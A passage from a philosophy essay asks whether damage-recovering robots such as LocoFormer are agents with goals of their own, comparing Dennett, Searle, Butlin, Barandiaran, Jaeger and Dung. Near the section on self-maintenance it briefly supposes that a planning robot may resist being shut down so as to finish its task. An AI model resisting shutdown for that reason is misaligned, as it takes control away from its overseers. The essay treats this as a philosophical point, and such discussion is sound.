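Pauer-Studer objects that this explains the robot's movements without making it an agent in the full sense. An agent has to consider whether it has a reason to act on a desire, and has to choose how it gets from its beliefs and desires to an action. A robot can't choose its program, because the program is what makes it a robot. This is a sensible account of people and organisations that have to answer for what they do, but it is too strict as a test of agency in general. A dog that digs under a fence to reach some meat has presumably not considered whether it has a good reason to want it.

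Another objection is that a puppet can pass Dennett's test. The faceless vehicles in the experiments by Pohl and colleagues seemed to aim for the gap between two cubes, but a person was driving them. Dennett has a good answer, which is that the pattern is real but belongs to the vehicle and driver together, and predictions based on the vehicle's apparent goal will fail as soon as the driver puts down the controls.

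Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, contrasts accounts like Dennett's with realist ones, which require real internal representations of certain kinds. A realist would want to look inside the limping robot before deciding whether it is an agent. The robot made of modules would have trouble meeting the demand for unity of purpose in Shea's title, because after an amputation its policy moves the limping body and the severed leg at the same time, with no common destination.

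### Borrowed goals

John Searle thought that views like Dennett's leave out what matters most. In 1980 he imagined a person in a locked room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook for matching symbols. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that a computer inside a robot with a camera and arms would understand. Searle answered that the symbols could come from the camera and the person's replies could move the arms, but the person wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before.

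In the same spirit, a clerk could do LocoFormer's arithmetic by hand, though far too slowly for a real robot. The clerk receives numbers, multiplies and adds them, and sends other numbers back. When a leg comes off, the incoming numbers change, but the clerk keeps calculating without learning that a leg is missing, or even that there is a robot. On Searle's view, the calculation alone doesn't give the rest of the system any knowledge of the leg either. The engineers wanted the robot to cross the room, and people who say that it "wants to reach the wall" are extending the engineers' purpose to their tool. *Machine Intentions* describes a similar puzzle raised by sceptics, who ask how an artifact could act of its own accord if its design specification completely determines what it is for.

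The standard reply to the Chinese room is that the person is only one part of the system, and no single part of a brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, and so contain the whole system, but still not understand Chinese. People who accept the original reply usually aren't persuaded by this.

Dennett argued that a machine's goals can be its own even if they came from somebody else. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, so you put your body into hibernation and build a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers for hundreds of years, and you can't foresee what it will meet, so it must be able to make its own plans. Searle would have to say that all its goals are really yours. But according to Dennett, natural selection produced human beings in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes, so if the robot's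 goals aren't its own because of where they came from, neither are ours.

Searle could reply that genes have no purposes for us to borrow, whereas engineers do. Even so, Dennett's example makes it hard to hold that a goal's origin alone decides whose goal it is. Parents may have a child so that somebody will take over the farm, and the child may grow up to want the farm. But the example does little to show that the limping robot has goals of its own, because that robot is far simpler than the guardian of the sleeping body and never has to work out what to do when its instructions no longer fit the situation.

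Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) argue in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* that a bacterium also just follows rules, since natural forces and its present state determine what it does. If following rules didn't prevent meaning from eventually arising in living things, they argue, it doesn't rule out meaning in programs. They wrote a program that starts with no representation of its goals. It observes its own actions and their results, infers which goals would explain them, and then works out what each action contributed. They call the result a "cold" concern, because the program has information about what matters to its goals but doesn't feel anything. A robot with such a program could register that a lost leg makes the wall harder to reach.

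But the program is then attributing goals to itself in the same way that spectators attribute them to robots. Botelho and colleagues accept that these goals may not drive the program's behaviour and may only be its way of making sense of itself. If a robot used this method to report that it wanted to reach the wall, it could be as mistaken as anyone watching it.

### Can learning make a goal the robot's own?

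In a 1988 book, the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed learning as a possible source of ownership. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks, the pellets taste good, and the state comes to cause pecking because it occurred with red pellets. The bird's own history has thus given the state the function of indicating pellets, without anyone having to interpret it that way.

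Dretske sets three conditions for an action: an internal state is correlated with something in the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. LocoFormer seems to meet them. The activity in its network differs from one kind of body to another, and training kept the weights that turned this activity into suitable movements. Dretske himself would have been reluctant to agree. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be learned and nothing learned can be artificial. As Butlin remarks, this is surprising, because Dretske had already written about networks that learn.

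Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that far too many things would otherwise count. A thermostat has a state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant, must have some internal state that goes with the season, because its flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin admits that more needs to be said, but accepts the requirement and argues that it is still too weak. A network that only labels photographs meets Dretske's conditions but doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

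Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that the system comes to produce an output because of what the output makes possible later. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses a reward, a common method called Q-learning does this by keeping an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of the error

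R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot on three legs can either lurch forward at once, which earns 4 points and ends in a fall, or shift its weight back, which earns nothing but allows a step worth 10 (the numbers are invented). If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for shifting starts at 0, the first error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The program raises its estimate part of the way toward 9, and after enough repetitions it gets close. The robot then shifts its weight first, although lurching would earn more immediately. For Butlin, this makes shifting its weight an action.

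Butlin doesn't discuss the four damage-recovering robots, but the account gives fairly clear verdicts on them.

| Robot | How its behaviour comes about | Agent on Butlin's account? |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, models its own body | Learns a model of its body, then uses it to choose a gait | Probably, because learning supplies the model it plans with |
| 2015, searches a map of gaits | Tries gaits separately and keeps a good one | Probably not, because it doesn't learn how one action sets up the next |
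| 2025, LocoFormer | Trained on the total reward over whole attempts | Yes |
| 2026, robot made of modules | Trained to copy the actions of experts | No, although the experts it copied were agents |

Training on examples can make a network behave exactly like a system that learned from rewards. Butlin concludes that this mimic isn't an agent, because agency depends on a system's history as well as on what it is now disposed to do. The original system behaves as it does because of the results of its behavior, whereas the mimic was trained to copy it.

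Butlin still counts systems as agents when their weights are "frozen" after training, as LocoFormer's are, because their outputs result from the right kind of learning. It is less clear whether training in simulation is the right kind for a physical robot. The falls that shaped the weights happened to simulated bodies, and the engineers then copied the finished weights onto a machine that had never fallen. Butlin's claims concern particular running systems, not the algorithm in general, and this one did not go through those falls itself. It is like a newborn foal, which can stand because of what happened to its ancestors. On Dretske's account, the foal's standing would not count as an action if it is purely innate.

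Simulation seems to be a smaller problem than copying, because a fall in a simulator shapes the learning program just as a real one would. Even with copying, it would be strange if a program lost its goals because somebody moved it to a new computer. LocoFormer's memory also includes falls on the robot itself, so what happened to that machine partly explains its gait.

Learning may therefore give a robot a goal in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The goal is still whatever the reward measured, mainly matching the commanded speed and direction. Butlin also stresses that an agent in this sense doesn't need to have a goal in mind or pass the test in which psychologists devalue an outcome, so LocoFormer can qualify even if it fails that test.

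### Having something to lose

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde began with living things. In 2009 they proposed that an agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings, be a source of its own activity, and act under norms that arise from its own upkeep. A bacterium meets all three conditions. It makes and repairs its own membrane and powers its own swimming. Sugar is good for it because without food these processes would stop and it would die.

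Activity that starts within a system isn't enough for agency. A tremor starts in a person's own body, but the person isn't doing it. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, focus on the hierarchical structures through which a system controls itself, and connect these with goal-directedness. Their account helps to distinguish a robot that runs its own policy from one operated by remote control. Barandiaran and colleagues also require that something is at stake for the system.

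Their term for this is precariousness, the condition of a system that ceases to exist unless its own activity keeps it going. A rock persists without doing anything, but a candle flame lasts only as long as its heat keeps melting and vaporising wax. The limping robot is more like the rock, because it could be switched off for a year and still be the same robot. Its walking doesn't repair the leg or make any of its other parts, so it would last at least as long if it lay still. When it falls, it fails by the engineers' standard. The contrast isn't perfect, because some tiny animals can dry out, stop almost all activity for years and revive in water, although they had to build themselves first.

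Jaeger (2024) uses this difference in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* to argue that artificial "agents" are not and will not become proper agents. In a cell, metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into membranes and other working parts. The membranes in turn maintain the conditions that folding and metabolism need. Jaeger concludes that any organism's first goal is to go on existing, and that nobody had to give it that goal. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when large datasets make this hard to see. Putting the algorithm into a robot doesn't change this, because computers are built to keep software separate from hardware, whereas in a cell the two continually produce each other.

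On this view, a system has goals of its own only because it is already keeping itself alive, so a wish to survive is not an optional addition to an agent's other goals. Jaeger allows for exceptions, such as animals that sacrifice themselves for their relatives. A mountaineer who risks her life is still an agent because her body is still maintaining itself, but a robot that has never maintained itself can't have goals of its own.

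Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, as some have since the early work on cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules), but he thinks such a simulation must always be incomplete. Botelho and colleagues' point about rules is a fair reply to part of this, because a bacterium swimming up a gradient follows physical laws as strictly as a robot does. Jaeger answers that organisms also make the structures that constrain what those laws produce. This does distinguish organisms from today's robots, but it doesn't show that nobody could build a machine that makes its own parts. The question is also separate from how capable AI systems are, since a program can solve a very hard problem without having chosen it.

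### Robots that look after themselves

Some researchers have tried to give a machine a stake of this kind, or proposed ways to do it. In 2000, Di Paolo described a simulated robot with two light sensors and two motors. Simulated evolution selected controllers that steered toward lights and kept the activity of each artificial neuron within set bounds. When a neuron's activity left these bounds, its connections changed until the activity returned within them.

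Di Paolo then swapped the two sensors, so that light on the left registered on the right, much as it would through goggles that reverse the visual field. At first the robots turned away from the lights, as Braitenberg's carts do when somebody crosses their wires. But the activity of their neurons went out of bounds and the connections between them changed. Given enough time, some robots began to approach lights again, although their evolution had never included the swap.

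These robots restored their behaviour by restoring something inside themselves, which is closer to how an animal recovers than a search for the fastest gait is. But an overactive neuron didn't put the robot in any danger. The robot's neurons were stable when it steered toward lights only because the selection had favoured both, and a designer could have made them stable when it avoided lights.

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could really be damaged, detect the damage and act to keep its body within working limits. They hoped that such a robot might develop something like feelings about its own condition. This would go well beyond the health estimates of Zhang and colleagues, in whose simulation the robot's actions had no effect on the health of its joints.

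One objection is that a machine can regulate its battery without anything mattering to it. A phone dims its screen when the charge falls below 20%. If an engineer connected the same routine to the number of red blocks on a table, the program would regulate the blocks just as reliably. Defenders of self-maintenance can answer that the battery is different because the program would stop running if it were empty, but would keep running without the blocks.

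That answer also covers some very simple machines. One example is a pump that keeps a cellar dry and has its motor on the cellar floor. If the pump fails to keep the water down, the motor shorts out and the pump never runs again. Its activity keeps it working, but hardly anyone would say that it minds the water. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the pump wards off only one danger and doesn't make any of its own parts. But requiring an agent to make its own parts comes close to requiring it to be alive.

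"Mattering" may also mean two things. If it means feeling, the objection applies to bacteria too, since they maintain themselves but few people think they feel anything. If it means only that some outcomes are good or bad for the system's continued existence, bacteria qualify, and a robot that really had to keep itself in existence might too. *Desire homuncularism* connects "real caring" with having something at stake, and suggests that a system indifferent to its goals is more like a tool and easier to shut down safely.

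But a robot that can plan may resist being shut down only so that it can finish its task. *Agency from a causal perspective* notes that a system that doesn't persist cannot coherently pursue a goal. It also notes that a satellite navigation system is somewhat goal-directed yet shows no drive to preserve itself. The limping robot shows no such drive either.

### More or less of an agent

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, scores systems on five dimensions of agency instead of giving a single yes or no. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also recommends using several dimensions rather than searching for the one correct definition. The table applies Dung's five dimensions to a bacterium and to a damaged robot that runs LocoFormer.

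| Dimension | Bacterium | Robot running LocoFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeks certain states despite disturbance | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy: starts to act by itself and relies on learning | Starts by itself | Learns, but walks when an operator commands it |
| Efficacy: affects the world without help | Yes | Yes |
| Planning: sensitive, through learning, to what an action makes possible later | No | Minimal |
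| Intentionality: acts for reasons | No | No |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension of agency and higher on at least one. The robot plans better than the bacterium, but the bacterium acts without being commanded, so neither has more agency overall.

Dung's account is flexible, but it adopts Dennett's view of minimal goals, and none of its dimensions measures whether a system maintains itself. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that the table leaves out the one thing the bacterium has and the robot lacks. Dung defends the choice on practical grounds, arguing that an account that rules out artificial agency from the start can't describe how artificial systems differ from one another.

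The last dimension is also disputed. In a 2023 article that Dung discusses, Butlin argued that some artificial systems act for reasons because they represent the results of their actions and how valuable those results are, and choose accordingly. On this view, they act on facts that count in favour of what they do. The 2006 robot does something similar when it picks a gait that carries its simulated body a long way. Dung replies that many philosophers require more, such as the ability to reflect on one's reasons and approve or reject them. None of the robots described so far evaluates whether its goal, such as reaching a wall, is worth pursuing.

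### Holding out against the wish to stop

People who say that a robot refuses to give up usually mean that it has a will, in the sense that one person can have a stronger will than another. This is more specific than saying it has agency.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who has decided to take the train tomorrow stops comparing it with the car and starts looking up departure times. They also tend not to reconsider the decision over something minor, such as a slight change in the price of petrol. Sticking to decisions is useful because people have little time for weighing options and others need to know what to expect of them.

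The 2015 robot does something similar on a small scale. Once its search settles on a gait, it doesn't search again until its speed drops by a set amount. But the search settles only how the robot walks. Nothing in the program evaluates whether to walk at all, so the robot has no decision about its destination to stand by. It isn't resisting a temptation to reopen that question, because its policy has no way to reopen it.

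*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) draws on reinforcement learning to question Bratman's view that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. If the criticism is right, a robot without these separate stages might still have intentions. LocoFormer, for instance, computes a new command at every time step and has no stage at which it decides. The criticism would make intention easier to find in a robot, but it wouldn't give the robot anything to hold out against.

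In 2009, Richard Holton made such resistance central to strength of will. In his account, a resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to defeat inclinations they expect to have later. If a smoker resolves on Monday to quit and a friend offers a cigarette on Friday, the smoker shows strength of will by keeping the resolution despite wanting the cigarette. Someone who has never wanted to smoke needs no strength of will to refuse.

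A person who has never wanted to smoke doesn't need willpower to avoid cigarettes. Similarly, nothing in the limping robot favours lying down, so its persistence isn't strength of will, however long it keeps going. LocoFormer's reward deducted points for high motor torque during training, but the policy doesn't use the reward while the robot is operating, so the deductions don't create a temptation to stop. Viewers may imagine that temptation because they know how much they would want to stop if they had to walk on a stump.

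An engineer could give a robot something to resist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot assigns a value of 10 to reaching the wall and a penalty to continuing, which is 4 at first but 12 once its joints have heated up. A robot that compared the two at every step would stop halfway. A second robot could resolve at the start to continue unless a sensor detects smoke, and could keep to that resolution even when the penalty reaches 12. It would then have an inclination to stop and a commitment that overrides it. Dennett could accept this as a simple kind of willpower if it helped to predict the robot, but Searle would say that neither the inclination nor the resolution is real.

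The second robot might also ruin its motors for a wall that wasn't worth the damage. Holton distinguishes strength of will from stubbornness, which is keeping to a decision when it would be reasonable to reconsider. A mountaineer who climbs on because she resolved not to let tiredness stop her may be strong-willed, but if she climbs on after seeing that the storm will probably kill her, she may just be stubborn. To show strength of will in Holton's sense, a robot would need to reconsider its decision when it has good reason to and otherwise keep to it. A single smoke sensor gives it little basis for judging which reasons are good.

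### The same robot, different verdicts

The positions differ most clearly on whether a robot is an agent with goals of its own. The table includes two of the real robots and an imaginary third.

| Position | LocoFormer, walking on stumps | Robot made of modules, limping | Imaginary robot that makes its own parts and falls apart if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes, as far as the goal helps to predict it | Yes, as far as the goal helps to predict it | Yes, as far as the goal helps to predict it |
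| Searle | No | No | Only if it has the same causal powers as a brain |
| Butlin | Yes | No | Only if it learned from what its actions led to |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | Yes, if it acts for the sake of its own upkeep |

Some of these disagreements are mostly about words. Dennett and Butlin can agree on how engineers trained the robot made of modules, how it works and what it will do next. But Dennett looks for a pattern in its behaviour, while Butlin looks for what produced the pattern, and they use similar words for what they find. More broadly, Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has subjective experience or any serious moral responsibility, which can conflict with what philosophers mean by the term.

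Searle and Dennett would still disagree if they used words the same way. Searle thinks brains produce something the robot's program cannot, while Dennett denies that anything is missing once the pattern is there. Watching the robot won't settle this, because both expect it to behave the same way.

Jaeger and Butlin disagree partly about a word, since Jaeger uses "agency" in the biological sense and would like people to stop using the term "AI agent". But he also predicts that algorithms will never set their own goals. A robot that abandoned the goal it was trained to pursue and took up an unrelated one would be some evidence against him. He could reply that the new goal must still trace back to something its designers did, but children's goals also trace back partly to their parents and teachers.

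None of these positions gives a good reason to say that LocoFormer wants to survive. They would lead to different conclusions about a robot that passed the test with the gates by giving up distance to stay on, and kept doing so when the gates changed. Dennett could say that this robot wanted to stay on. Barandiaran and colleagues would ask whether being off threatens its existence, and it doesn't if the robot can be left off for a year and still work.
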